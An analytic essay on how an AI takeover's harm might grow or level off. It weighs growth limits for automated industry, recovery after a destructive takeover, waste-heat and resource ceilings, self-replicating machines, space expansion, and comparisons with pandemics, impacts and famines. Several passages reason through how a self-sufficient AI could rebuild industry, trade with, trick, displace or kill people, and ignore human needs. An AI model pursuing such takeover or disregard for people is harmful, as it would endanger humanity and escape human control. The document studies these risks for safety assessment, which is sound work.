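Economists who expect slow growth often argue that the least productive tasks limit total output. Jones and Tonetti tested this idea on American data. They found that 87% of productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have been lost if companies had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, even if the machines they already had kept improving at the historical rate. Machines improved much faster than people did, but this helped little with the tasks people still did.

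A simple formula shows how strong the effect can be. Let output be

Y = 1 / (0.95/M + 0.05/H),

where M is the amount of work that machines do on 95% of tasks and H is the amount that people do on the other 5%, both compared with today. If M rises a thousandfold and H stays the same, output rises less than twentyfold.

Binder replies that H wouldn't stay the same. If people still had to do one task in 20, everyone whose job had disappeared could move to those tasks, and production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. He thinks machines would probably have learned the remaining tasks by then.

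This is a good answer in an ordinary economy, if people can learn the work and are willing to move, but a worse one after a violent takeover. If nine-tenths of the workers had died, the 20-fold margin would shrink to twofold, and the survivors might not cooperate.

Jones and Tonetti's evidence also supports Binder in one way, because most of the growth they measured came from extending automation to more tasks. An economy that automated every task would have no human weak links left. Binder says in his series that a forecast of slow growth amounts to a forecast that full automation won't happen, and that such a forecast may be right. But machines could also be weak links, since one slow process performed by robots would hold back everything that depended on it.

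### Building times, chips and copper

Slow construction has a limited effect on Binder's estimate. Most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla finished its Shanghai plant in 168 days. The effective delay is about half the construction time, because much of the material arrives near the end. Even if every building took roughly four years, for an average delay of two years, his doubling time with plants running day and night would rise only from 0.9 to 1.4 years.

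Chips are a more serious worry. In the comments on the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader argued that doubling advanced chip production every year might be the main obstacle, because the sector is very complex and slow to expand. Binder answered that chip-making accounts for only a small part of the capital in a fast-growing economy, so builders could make up for long waits by starting more plants earlier. He added that he hadn't looked at it in detail and that a bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger sector.

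Estimates based on input-output tables can miss bottlenecks, because the tables measure industries in dollars and average over everything inside them. If a single firm makes a machine that every advanced chip plant needs, the tables show a modest purchase of equipment. They don't show that no other firm can make the machine, or how long a second firm would need to learn. Such a bottleneck wouldn't necessarily prevent explosive growth, since robots might run on older kinds of chip that are easier to produce, but it could delay that growth by years.

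Metals would limit growth less in the early years. Mining is only about 1% of output in Binder's calculation, so even if copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed 20 times as much capital as today, the growth rate would fall only from 0.79 to 0.75 per year. Oil would limit growth more, because building an economy four times as large would use up most of what remains. Replacing fossil fuels with solar or nuclear power would lengthen the doubling time from about 0.9 years to roughly 1.5.

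However, Binder's estimates for individual metals stop at an economy ten times today's size, which is only 3.3 doublings. By then, miners would be working ore that is about 0.15% copper, compared with 0.5% now. Somewhere near 0.1%, most of the remaining copper is locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting it might take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Aluminium could replace copper in most electrical equipment, though motors and cables would be bulkier. So scarce minerals probably wouldn't prevent the first few doublings, but Binder's figures can't support a claim about the tenth.

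Another reader of the series asked who would want all these goods, since nobody buys a car every other day. Someone replied by comparing this to building automated factories on an alien planet. The factories can multiply even if the local animals don't want the products. If the animals have something useful, the builder can trade with them, trick them, push them out or kill them, and production grows in every case. The objection still has some force in the world the reader asked about, where people kept control. It has very little after a takeover, although the AI would still need its own reason to keep building.

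Binder treats regulation as a delay, because countries that allowed robots would soon outgrow those that banned them. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That seems right, because the calculation gives the fastest growth that a set of production methods allows, and accidents, bad plans and missing parts would slow a real industry.

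### Starting from damaged industry

Both studies begin with an intact economy at peace. A takeover could involve war, sabotage and the collapse of power grids, and it might leave the winner with very little to build on.

If growth is exponential, even enormous losses take surprisingly little time to make good. An AI left with 1% of the world's industry would need

log2(100) ≈ 6.6

doublings to get back to where it started. With a doubling time of one year that is less than seven years, and with the 2.2 years in the table's last row it is about fifteen. Losing 99.9% would add only another 3.3 doublings.

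The second part of Binder's series contains a similar result for an automated industry that grows from outside investment. If investors put 13% of a country's output into it every year, total output doubles in about five years. If they put in only 0.1%, it still doubles in about twelve years. But in that model the old economy keeps delivering whatever machinery the new one orders, and the old economy might not survive a destructive takeover.

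The figure of 6.6 doublings also assumes that 1% of everything survives. In the earlier example of an economy with only steel and machinery, growth resumes at the old rate if 1% of the mills and 1% of the machinery factories survive. If instead half the mills survive and every machinery factory burns down, a quarter of the economy's machines remain, 25 times as many as in the first case, but they can make only steel. The growth rate is then zero unless the AI can convert some of them to other work.

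Real industry has many more links, and some of them depend on a handful of sites. Destroying a few chip plants in Taiwan would hardly change the percentage of world industrial capacity that survived, but it could leave an AI unable to make computers for new robots. A chip plant also produces nothing below some minimum size, so 1% of a plant would not produce 1% of the chips.

A damaged industry could fall back on older methods for some products. Binder's analysis using American production methods from 1947 suggests that steel and other basic materials would be fairly easy to make with simpler equipment. But he had to assume that the 2017 economy supplied robots and computers, because the older methods could not produce them. An AI that had lost its chip plants would not have that supply.

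While it rebuilt them, the rest of its equipment would wear out. American industrial equipment loses roughly 10–20% of its value a year, although part of that loss comes from new models making old ones obsolete. If replacing a missing plant took five years and surviving machines wore out at 15% a year, only 44% of those machines would remain by the end. The recovery would then need 1.2 more doublings, on top of the five years lost.

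Other losses would hardly slow the machines. Houses, shops and offices make up much of the world's built wealth, but Binder finds that an automated economy would gain at most a few months by converting surplus buildings and equipment to industrial use. An AI could therefore lose most of the world's cities and still grow almost as fast if it kept its mines, power stations and factories, including the few irreplaceable plants.

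## Where physical growth would stop

A machine industry would stop growing when it ran short of materials, energy or ways to get rid of its heat. The harm to people would depend on whether it stopped before making the Earth unlivable. Heat is the easiest limit to calculate, because nearly all the energy an industry uses ends up as heat, however efficient its machines are.

### Waste heat

*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) puts the world's energy production at 633 exajoules a year, or about 20 terawatts (trillion watts). By its figures, the Earth absorbs about 121,000 terawatts of sunlight and radiates the same amount back into space. Waste heat therefore adds very little today. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) calculates that waste heat comes to 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse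 gases people have released.

For waste heat to equal 1% of the absorbed sunlight, energy use would have to double about six times:

log2(0.01 × 121,000 / 20) ≈ 5.9.

For 10%, it would have to double about nine times.

The Earth can shed extra heat only by getting warmer. The power that a surface radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so Balbi and Lingam's formula for the warming amounts to

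ΔT = T0 × [(1 + x)^(1/4) − 1],

where x is waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight and T0 is the present average temperature, 288 kelvin (15°C). Adding 1% gives 0.7°C of warming, and adding 10% gives 6.9°C.

Balbi and Lingam acknowledge that these are probably underestimates, because the formula leaves out changes in the climate that would add to the warming. For example, warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. The common estimate of about 3°C of eventual warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide corresponds to about 0.8°C for each extra watt per square metre. At that rate, 1% gives about 1.9°C and 10% gives about 19°C. The 19°C figure is very rough, since nobody knows whether warming would stay proportional with so much added heat.

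Balbi and Lingam take three warming thresholds from earlier research. Rapid warming of 6°C might make biodiversity collapse worldwide. At 12°C, heat stress could make large parts of the Earth uninhabitable for most mammals, including people. At about 42°C, the planet would start to lose its water. The table shows when energy use would reach each threshold, using the formula without climate feedbacks. The last column assumes growth of 2% a year, roughly the average since industrialisation.

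| Limit | Energy use (terawatts) | Doublings from today | Years at 2% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6°C of warming | 10,400 | 9.0 | 313 |
| 12°C of warming | 21,500 | 10.1 | 349 |
| 42°C of warming | 88,000 | 12.1 | 419 |
| Surface at 100°C | 220,000 | 13.4 | 465 |

With the higher climate sensitivity, warming would reach 6°C after 7.6 doublings of energy use instead of 9.0. If energy use doubled every year, that would be about 17 months earlier. When growth is that fast, a large uncertainty about the climate changes the date only slightly.

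Balbi and Lingam's main result is that a planet would become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years of the start of exponential growth if its energy use grew by about 1% a year. *Kardashev's Conundrum* (2026) claims that historical data rule out steady growth even at that rate. It also describes ten scenarios that Haqq-Misra and colleagues drew up for the next thousand years, only four of which involve continued growth. These are good reasons not to extrapolate growth in human energy use over centuries. They matter less for an industry that doubled every year or two, which could reach the first threshold in a decade or two.

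The oceans would delay the warming a little. At the 10% mark, each year's waste heat would be about 3.8 × 10^23 joules, enough to warm the top hundred metres of the sea by around 2.5°C. The deep ocean would take much longer to warm, but that would do little to protect people at the surface.

Nachtrieb and Smith set their heat limit at 100°C, when water boils. That is far too late for people, but it may be closer to the limit for machines. Between 12°C of warming and a surface at 100°C, energy use could still rise tenfold. Hotter surroundings would reduce the efficiency of power stations, which can be at most

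1 − Tcold / Thot.

An engine running on steam at 600 kelvin could turn at most 52% of its heat into work when the surroundings were at 15°C, and 38% when they were at 100°C. That loss would slow the industry but not stop it. Heat would eventually limit the machines, but people would reach their limit about three doublings earlier.

Metals might run short before waste heat limits growth. Waste heat reaches 1% of absorbed sunlight at about 60 times today's energy use, well beyond the tenfold growth that Binder's estimates for metals cover. If machines couldn't find substitutes for those metals, heat might never become the main problem.

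### Land, water and air

Nuclear and fossil power add more heat than solar power because they release energy that would have stayed in the fuel. Sunlight warms the ground whether or not anyone collects it. A solar panel adds heat only by absorbing light that the ground would have reflected into space.

Suppose a square metre of pale ground receives an average of 200 watts of sunlight and reflects 30% of it, so it absorbs 140 watts. A solar panel there that reflects only 10% would absorb 180 watts. If it turned 40 of those watts into electricity, they would still become heat when used, so all 180 watts would heat the planet, 40 more than with bare ground. A nuclear plant that converted a third of its heat into electricity would add 120 watts of heat to supply the same 40 watts. On ground as dark as the panel, the panel would add no heat. In Balbi and Lingam's ideal case, a perfectly black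 and perfectly efficient panel adds 0.3 watts of heat for every watt of power.

But solar power takes up land. At 40 watts per square metre, supplying today's 20 terawatts would take half a million square kilometres, about 0.3% of the world's land. After six doublings the panels would cover about a fifth of the land, and after eight about 85%. An industry that chose solar power to avoid overheating the planet would therefore start to displace farms and forests at about the same stage. It could gain time by floating panels on the sea. Covering the whole planet with black panels would cause 27°C of warming, according to Balbi and Lingam's formula, and nothing could grow underneath them.

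Water might run short even earlier in some places. Many power stations and data centres keep cool by evaporating water. Removing all the waste heat at the 1% mark by evaporating fresh water would take around 15,000 cubic kilometres a year, more than a third of the flow of all the world's rivers. The industry could use seawater or air cooling instead, so a global water shortage isn't inevitable. But if the AIs running it didn't care about people, they would have no reason to leave rivers alone where they were convenient.

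Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels would do serious damage long before waste heat did. By Nachtrieb and Smith's estimates, the world's coal, oil and gas would cover present energy use for about 1,000 years. If energy use doubled every year, an industry running entirely on these fuels would exhaust them in nine or ten years. Other pollution is harder to predict, but machines don't breathe, so they would have little need to filter their exhaust.

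These limits also interact. *Designing sustainability under Earth-system rate constraints* (Halloy, Chatzimpiros and colleagues, 2026) argues that a change in energy use, material use or waste affects the other two. Mining poorer copper ore, for example, would take more energy and leave more waste rock, so a shortage of metal could cause the heat and land problems to arrive sooner.

### Machines that consume living matter

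In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas made an early attempt to calculate how heat would limit the growth speed of "gray goo", a hypothetical swarm of microscopic robots that turn living things into copies of themselves. Eric Drexler had described the danger in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*.

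Freitas estimates that the smallest such robot might copy itself in about 100 seconds. If heat were no obstacle and the robots started from enough places, they could convert all life on Earth in a little over two hours. But he expects them to release about 100 megajoules of heat for every kilogram they build. The shortest time for the last and largest round of copying is roughly

t = E / (Pout − Psun),

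where E is the heat that the robots release, Pout is the power the Earth radiates at the highest temperature they allow, and Psun is the power it receives from the Sun. He puts the mass of all living things at about 5 × 10^15 kilograms, so E is about 5 × 10^23 joules. If the Earth warmed by only 4°C, it could shed nearly 10,000 terawatts of extra heat, and the process would take about 20 months.

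Robots that tolerated more warming could finish sooner. They would need about seven months if they let the Earth reach 27°C, about 19°C warmer than the starting temperature in his simple model. They would reach the heat limit when their total mass was only 0.001% of the mass of living things, with about 17 doublings and most of the killing still to come. After that, their growth would be linear rather than exponential, because the planet could shed only a fixed amount of heat each day and the robots could therefore add only a fixed mass. Each doubling would take twice as long as the last.

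Hal Finney argued in a mailing-list reply, *Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000), that Freitas had made the robots too inefficient. He pointed out that by Freitas's own figures, plants release only 38 megajoules per kilogram of carbon. At 10 megajoules per kilogram, the seven months would shrink to about three weeks. Freitas had argued that early designs would probably waste a lot of energy. That may be right, but it is weak evidence about what a superintelligence might build later. Finney also objected that noticing the robots wouldn't guarantee stopping them.

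Another reply, *Re: poly: New paper on Grey Goo problem*, raises a problem that matters more for an AI takeover. McCluskey (2000) argues that the robots could kill living things without converting them into more robots. They might turn 10% of what they cut up into new robots and store the rest, which would let the destruction spread about ten times faster than Freitas calculated. Similarly, a bulldozer can clear a forest with far less energy than a factory would need to turn the trees into bulldozers. So Freitas's heat limit applies to how fast machines can multiply, but they could kill people much faster than that.

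Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, add that real machines would wear out, or switch to other work once there were enough of them. Either would slow growth, but wear alone would stop it only if the average machine made at most one copy of itself before failing.

Freitas also checked whether oxygen would run out first, but burning all living matter would use only about half a percent of the oxygen in the air. He then considered solar-powered robots that float in the air and build copies of themselves from its carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen. Starting from a single robot, they could block nearly all sunlight within about two days. Their growth would then stop being exponential because they would be shading one another, but that would be too late to help anyone on the ground.

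Nobody has built anything like these robots, and Freitas thought they were very unlikely to arise by accident. But the heat calculation doesn't depend on their size, so it applies to factories too. If factories released 100 megajoules of heat for each kilogram they made, they could produce nearly 4 × 10^15 kilograms of goods a year while keeping their waste heat to 10% of the sunlight Earth absorbs. That is about three-quarters of Freitas's estimate of the mass of all living things.

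### From the Sun to the speed of light

An industry that expanded into space would next be limited by the Sun's total output. This is about 19 trillion times present energy use, or 44 doublings from today, according to Nachtrieb and Smith's figures. The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev calculated in 1964 that a civilisation growing by 1% a year would reach that level in 3,200 years. With one doubling a year it would take 44 years, though carrying materials between planets could make that pace hard to maintain. To capture that much sunlight, machines would have to surround the Sun with a swarm of solar collectors, known as a Dyson sphere.

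Beyond that, the industry would need other stars, and nothing can reach them faster than light. If stars are spread evenly through space, the power available within a distance R is

P = p × (4/3)πR³,

where p is the average power of the stars in each unit of volume. An industry expanding at the speed of light would have R = ct, where c is the speed of light and t is time, so its power could grow at most with the cube of time.

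The percentage growth rate of that volume is 3c/R, which shrinks as the industry spreads. Exponential growth at a rate r is therefore possible only while R is less than 3c/r. With a doubling time of one year, r is 0.693 and the limit on R is about 4.3 light-years, roughly the distance to the nearest star. At 2% annual growth, the limit is 150 light-years. An industry that had spread 10,000 light-years in every direction would need at least 2,600 more years to double again. It would take even longer in practice, because our galaxy is a thin disc and most of the extra volume would contain few stars.

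Under this kind of growth, the amount added each year would still rise even as the percentage growth rate fell. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) describes a model by McInnes in which growth continues at the frontier and levels off in regions that have run out of resources. Such a civilisation could fill the galaxy in a few million years. *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007) puts the minimum time to use up resources at 100,000 years for the galaxy and 60 million years for the Virgo cluster of galaxies. The expansion of the universe would set the final limit. Measured by lost stars, the harm would level off, but only after billions of years.

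Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) argue in *Eternity in six hours* that starting this expansion would take surprisingly little energy. They consider 30-gram machines that could land in another galaxy and build copies of themselves. Including the fuel for slowing down, which makes up most of the launch weight, a probe would weigh about 35 tonnes if it travelled at half the speed of light and braked using nuclear fission, or about 5 kilograms if it travelled at 99% of the speed of light and braked using antimatter. Launching enough probes to begin settling the whole reachable universe would take about six hours of the Sun's output.

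Armstrong and Sandberg call this exploratory engineering, meaning designs that fit known physics but that nobody can build yet. They assume machines can eventually do any task without human labour, and that people can learn to copy anything in nature. They also calculate that millions of galaxies are close enough for aliens using similar methods to have reached us by now. We see no sign of them, which could mean that intelligent life is rare, or that this kind of expansion is much harder than it looks.

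### Whether industry in space would spare the Earth

Balbi and Lingam see three possible futures for a civilisation whose energy use keeps growing. It can make its planet uninhabitable, stop growing, or move its industry into space. *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026) suggests starting with AI data centres, which could run on constant sunlight and radiate their heat directly into space. But if the industry sent energy down to the surface instead, the Earth would have to shed it as heat, just as it sheds heat from a nuclear plant.

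An AI could start expanding into space without overheating the Earth. Suppose launching a kilogram took a billion joules, which allows for very inefficient rockets. Launching a million tonnes of equipment would then use about as much energy as the world now uses in 14 hours. If that equipment could copy itself using material from the Moon or the asteroids, nearly all later growth could happen there.

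Starting an industry in space wouldn't stop growth on the ground. If half of all industry moved off the planet and the rest kept growing at the old rate, the Earth would reach the same level of waste heat one doubling later. If 99.9% moved, the delay would be about ten doublings, or ten years if industry doubled every year. The Earth would be safe from waste heat only if the industry that stayed behind stopped growing. This might happen because building in space became cheaper, or because the AI chose to protect people.

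Balbi and Lingam also mention reflective particles and giant sunshades, which could cool the planet by reducing the sunlight it absorbs. Cancelling waste heat equal to 10% of absorbed sunlight would mean cutting that sunlight by 10%, and plants would lose a tenth of their light. After three more doublings of energy use, the shades would have to block 80% of the sunlight.

Collectors around the Sun would eventually darken the Earth as well. A swarm spread evenly around the Sun would intercept 1% of its light about 37 doublings from now, 28 doublings after waste heat on the ground would have reached 10%. The delay could be 28 years or many centuries, depending on how fast the industry grew. A denser swarm could make the Earth too dark for plants, unless the AI chose to leave a gap in it. The planet might still stay warm, because collectors closer to the Sun would give off their waste heat as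 infrared radiation and some of it would reach us.

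## How pandemics, impacts and other catastrophes run their course

A machine industry could double ten or more times before heat stopped it. Most other disasters reach a limit much earlier. A virus runs out of people to infect, and the dust from an asteroid impact falls back to the ground. People who expect the harm from a takeover to level off often have such disasters in mind, but *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* argues that a takeover would lack their limits. Judging these comparisons requires knowing what ends each disaster and whether the harm ends at the same time.

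### How an epidemic burns out

The simplest model of an epidemic divides people into those who can still catch the disease, those who are infectious, and those who have recovered or died. Call the three shares of the population s, i and r. If β measures how fast infectious people pass on the disease and γ how fast they stop being infectious, then

ds/dt = −βsi and dr/dt = γi.

The ratio β/γ is R0, the number of people that one infectious person would infect if nobody were immune. Dividing the first equation by the second eliminates both i and time:

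ds/dr = −R0 × s.

If almost everyone can catch the disease at the start, the solution is s = e^(−R0 r). At the end nobody is infectious, so s = 1 − r. Writing z for the final value of r, the share of people who ever caught the disease, gives

z = 1 − e^(−R0 z).

*Stochastic epidemic models* (2009) interprets this to mean that the share of people who escape infection, 1 − z, must equal the chance of avoiding infection by everyone in the share z who caught the disease. *Mathematical epidemiology of infectious diseases* (2025) points out that R0 alone determines z. If a disease spread twice as fast but people recovered twice as fast, the epidemic would end sooner but infect just as many people.

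Solving the equation by trial and error gives a z of about 0.80 for R0 = 2 and about 0.94 for R0 = 3. The epidemic starts to shrink well before it has infected that many people, once the share who can still catch the disease falls below 1/R0. With R0 = 2, this happens when half the population has caught it, and another 30% catch it afterward.

Even if a disease with R0 = 3 killed everyone it infected, 6% of humanity, or nearly 500 million people, would escape infection. But this assumes that people have fewer contacts as the population shrinks. If the living kept meeting as many people as before, a growing share of those they met would be infectious, and the disease would eventually reach everyone. In a real disaster, people would probably stay apart.

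### Waves, variants and changed behaviour

The model also assumes that immunity lasts, that the disease stays the same and that people don't change their behaviour. Suppose an epidemic with R0 = 2 has ended, and a chance mutation then produces a variant that can reinfect half of those who recovered. About 60% of the population can now catch it, so each infectious person initially infects 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 others, and a second wave infects about 19% of the population.

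*Four Global Catastrophic Risks* predicts that a severe pandemic would come in several waves and last three to five years or longer. COVID-19 roughly fits this description. *Assessing natural global catastrophic risks* (Baum, 2022) gives an official count of 5.5 million deaths by January 2022, about two years after the outbreak began, and the official count has since risen only to about 7 million. Both counts are too low. Baum cites an estimate of 12.7 million for the same month that includes unrecorded deaths, and many countries later tested less. Even so, deaths have slowed, but the virus still kills people every year, so the total is rising slowly rather than approaching a fixed ceiling.

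Changed behaviour can end an epidemic much earlier than the formula predicts. The 2014–2016 Ebola outbreak infected more than 28,000 people and killed over 11,000, according to *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction. Early estimates put R0 at around 1.5 to 2, so the formula would have predicted that 58–80% of the population would be infected. But only about 0.1% of the more than 20 million people in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, the three worst-affected countries, caught the disease.

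Stauffer and colleagues cite the outbreak as an example of a slow, badly coordinated response. Even so, health workers isolated patients and traced their contacts, families accepted safer burials, and the average patient soon infected fewer than one other person.

### Dust, ash and smoke

About 66 million years ago, an asteroid some 10 kilometres wide struck what is now Chicxulub in Mexico. If it was made of ordinary rock and arrived at 20 kilometres per second, the impact released about 3 × 10^23 joules. An industry whose waste heat equalled 10% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs would release a little more than that every year.

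The climate took longer to settle than the ground did. A team including Senel and Claeys modelled the fine dust from the impact and found that it might have stayed in the air for up to 15 years and cooled the world by as much as 15°C (Scientific American, 2023). Senel estimates that the impact winter lasted 15 to 20 years in total.

The darkness was shorter. Senel told Discover Magazine that dust stopped photosynthesis worldwide for almost 620 days in the model, while sulphur and soot had weaker effects that lasted less than six months. According to the team, photosynthesis then started to recover and was back to normal within three to four years of the impact (CNN, 2023).

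Other researchers give soot a larger role. *Darkness, not cold, likely responsible for dinosaur-killing extinction* (2020) describes an impact winter lasting several years, in which dust, sulphur and soot from forest fires blocked the Sun. It also cites earlier estimates that average temperatures fell by at least 26°C. The models therefore differ on which particles did the most damage and how cold it became. But all these particles eventually fall or wash out of the air, so both accounts imply that the direct effects faded within decades.

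Life took far longer to recover, although the death toll levelled off quickly. About three-quarters of plant and animal species died out. Ferns and plankton soon spread again in some places, but new species had to evolve before the world was as diverse as it had been. That took millions of years, at least 100,000 times as long as the winter.

Large volcanic eruptions cool the planet in a similar way, mostly because their sulphur forms droplets that reflect sunlight. *Four Global Catastrophic Risks* considers an eruption about the size of Tambora in 1815. The main phase would last less than a week, but the cooling would last three to five years. Stauffer and colleagues think that the effects of eruptions of this size or larger could last a decade or more, and that between 1 billion and 2.9 billion people could have less to eat in the immediate aftermath.

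The size of such a disaster is hard to establish even afterwards. Some researchers once thought that the much larger eruption of Toba, about 75,000 years ago, nearly wiped out humanity, and in one set of models the world cooled by 8–17°C. Baum cites newer work that found less than 4°C of cooling in the parts of Africa where people lived, and archaeological evidence that humans or their relatives survived in India.

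In a nuclear winter, soot from burning cities would rise into the upper atmosphere, block sunlight and ruin harvests. RAND's 2024 *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* estimates that a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people directly and billions indirectly. Stauffer and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 5 billion could starve. Hunger might therefore kill about ten times as many people as the explosions.

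Nuclear warheads can't copy themselves, so governments at war can use only those they already have and any their factories build during the fighting. But governments can respond to defences, fire again or choose other targets. In that respect nuclear war resembles a takeover more than an asteroid impact does. However, the war would probably destroy much of the industry that its participants needed to keep fighting, while a self-sufficient AI could protect and expand its own.

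### When harm spreads after its cause has ended

The famine estimates show why harm can continue after a hazard ends. Stauffer and colleagues distinguish the hazard from exposure (who and what is in its path) and vulnerability (how easily they are damaged). Under the same cloud of soot, a country with two years of grain in storage is less vulnerable than one that imports its food each week.

The team asked disaster experts which of 302 known hazards could escalate into a global catastrophe, and used 254 responses. All 26 people who rated international armed conflict thought it could, while 38 thought flash floods could and 39 thought they couldn't. The ten hazards that respondents most agreed could escalate also included deadly pandemics, nuclear winter, volcanic gases and infrastructure failure. Respondents said climate change and AI were missing from the list, and the team discusses both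 as forces that could make many other hazards worse.

According to the paper, escalating hazards tend to grow in exponential spurts, overwhelm emergency services and weaken the trust people need to work together. The 2011 earthquake and tsunami in Japan are a small example. They were over within hours, but they caused a nuclear accident at Fukushima that kept some residents from returning home for years. An independent investigation found that poor communication between the operator and the authorities made the accident worse.

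A simple sum shows when such a cascade levels off. Let D be the direct harm, and suppose that every unit of harm causes c further units. The total is

D × (1 + c + c² + c³ + …) = D / (1 − c),

as long as c is less than 1. If c is 0.5, the cascade doubles the direct harm. If c is 0.9, it multiplies it by ten, roughly the ratio between the deaths from nuclear famine and those from the explosions. If c is 1 or more, the total keeps growing until there is little left to damage, much as an epidemic grows when R0 is above 1.

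Famine could raise c. Hungry farmers might eat their seed grain or flee, which would reduce the next harvest, and countries might stop exporting food. Stauffer and colleagues recommend looking for "circuit-breaker" actions that slow or stop this kind of growth. Food stores and working trade routes would lower c without removing soot from the sky.

There is little evidence that c could stay above 1 across the whole world. The paper uses examples such as Hurricane Katrina, Chernobyl and the financial crisis of 2007–2008, and notes that none of them reached the scale of a global catastrophe. The survey recorded what experts thought was possible, not how likely it was. Past famines ended when harvests recovered, help arrived or there were fewer people to feed. Most such harm therefore seems to level off, but the level it reaches depends at least as much on the society as on the original hazard.

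Some harm also continues without anything copying itself, because natural systems respond slowly. According to *Four Global Catastrophic Risks*, sea levels would keep rising for more than a century even if greenhouse gas emissions fell to pre-industrial levels immediately, because the oceans adjust so slowly.

One disaster can also set off another. Baum gives the example of a world cooled by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. If a pandemic killed the people doing the spraying, or stopped them from working, temperatures would rise quickly. He calls this a "double catastrophe". A takeover might cause something similar if it interrupted a service that people relied on, even if the AI had no interest in harming them.

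A society can also lose relatively few people and still fail to recover. *No Place to Hide?*, a paper on how different regions would cope with a global catastrophe, treats withstanding the first shock and restoring essential services as separate parts of resilience. The distinction matters most for lost future value, because if survivors never rebuilt, the death toll could level off within a decade while the loss of what civilisation might have achieved kept growing. Bostrom and Ord think survivors of a collapse would very likely rebuild in most cases, but a more detailed analysis by Baum and colleagues is less optimistic.

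### What past survival can show

Humans have lived through ice ages, plagues and at least one enormous eruption, and some people take this as a sign that our species is very hard to kill. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, put numbers on the idea. If the risk of extinction from natural causes is μ per year, the chance of surviving for n years is

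(1 − μ)^n ≈ e^(−μn).

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the annual risk of extinction from natural causes were 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be less than one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. If the annual risk were 1 in 87,000, the chance would be about 10%, so the true risk is probably lower than that too. Using the longer record of the genus *Homo*, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the annual risk is likely below 1 in 870,000.

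Baum accepts that this record is some evidence about extinction, but thinks it is little evidence about how well modern civilisation would cope. Civilisation is only about 10,000 years old, and global civilisation is much younger. One rule of thumb he uses for events that have never happened puts the annual risk at 1/(3n), where n is the number of years without the event. With 200,000 years of survival, the risk is about 2 in a million, and with 250 years of industrial society it would be about 1 in 750. The second figure shows how little a short record can rule out, and isn't a realistic estimate of the risk.

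His best example is the solar storm of 1859, which disrupted telegraphs. Estimates of how often such storms occur range from once a century to once every 500 years, so humans have lived through between 400 and 2,000 of them, nearly all without noticing any harm. A similar storm today could damage electricity grids and satellites and cause losses of up to trillions of dollars, and recovery could take several years. We can learn almost nothing about such damage from the earlier storms, because there were no grids then.

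The same is true of disease. A pathogen that killed an isolated band of hunter-gatherers might have left no trace, but today it could travel by plane. Baum also lists ways a natural event could do harm only because of modern technology. Objects from space that hit the Earth or its atmosphere prompted some kind of military reaction seven times between 1990 and 2018, and he worries that a government might mistake the explosion from one for a nuclear attack. A volcanic eruption near Taiwan could interrupt the supply of computer chips.

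Unlike their ancestors, modern people can make vaccines, and astronomers have found more than 90% of the large asteroids and comets that pass near the Earth, none on course to hit it. Baum recognises that medicine and better monitoring reduce some of the danger, but he doesn't calculate whether the total risk has gone up or down. His argument is strongest as a warning that humanity's survival so far doesn't prove it is resilient.

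Humanity's survival record is a good reason to think that a hazard that doesn't seek people out would leave somebody alive, since people live in so many places. A common reply to worries about AI takeover cites this record, but it is weaker evidence there because it contains no case of humanity surviving an opponent that could search for the remaining people or take over the land they needed. The record also concerns small groups that could feed themselves, while most people now depend on machines and long supply lines. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues don't extend their bounds on the extinction rate to risks that earlier humans never faced.

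### Things that copy themselves without planning

Invasive species copy themselves, as machines might, but they don't plan. In 1859 a landowner in Australia released about two dozen rabbits, and by 1950 there were perhaps 600 million. That is nearly 25 doublings, or one every 3.7 years on average. The rabbits destroyed pasture and crowded out native animals, but the food supply limited how many there could be.

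In 1950 scientists released myxoma virus to control rabbits, and at first it killed more than 99% of those it infected. Within a couple of years the population had fallen to about 100 million. Evolution then partly undid the virus's effect, without any understanding on the rabbits' part, as milder strains spread and resistant rabbits left more offspring. By around 1990 there were again more than 200 million rabbits.

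Microbes adapt in the same way, but faster. Drugs favour resistant bacteria by killing their competitors. Stauffer and colleagues cite an estimate that drug-resistant bacteria played a part in 4.95 million deaths in 2019.

Replication becomes more dangerous when the thing that spreads doesn't depend on its victims. The brown tree snake reached Guam around the end of the Second World War and wiped out most of the island's native forest birds within a few decades. The snakes could also live on lizards and rats, so they kept hunting birds even as the birds became rare. If they had eaten only birds, many snakes would have starved, and a few birds might have survived.

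A short calculation shows the difference. Suppose the birds would increase at a rate b if left alone, while the snakes kill them at a rate k. The bird population after t years is

B(t) = B(0) × e^((b − k)t).

If b is 0.5 per year and other food keeps the snakes numerous enough to hold k at 0.8, a population of a million birds falls to about 120 in thirty years. If the snakes depended on the birds for food, k would fall as the birds declined, and the decline might stop.

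Guam is a small island with few places to hide, and its snakes eventually declined too. People would also fight back much better than birds. Still, the example shows that a species can disappear even when nothing is trying to exterminate it. An AI that still needed human workers would resemble a predator with only one kind of prey, while a self-sufficient AI would be more like Guam's snakes, which also had plenty of lizards to eat.

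Mirror bacteria might combine these problems. Many of the molecules in living things can take two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known organisms build proteins from left-handed amino acids and genes from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. None exists in nature and nobody has made one, but chemists can already make some mirror-image proteins.

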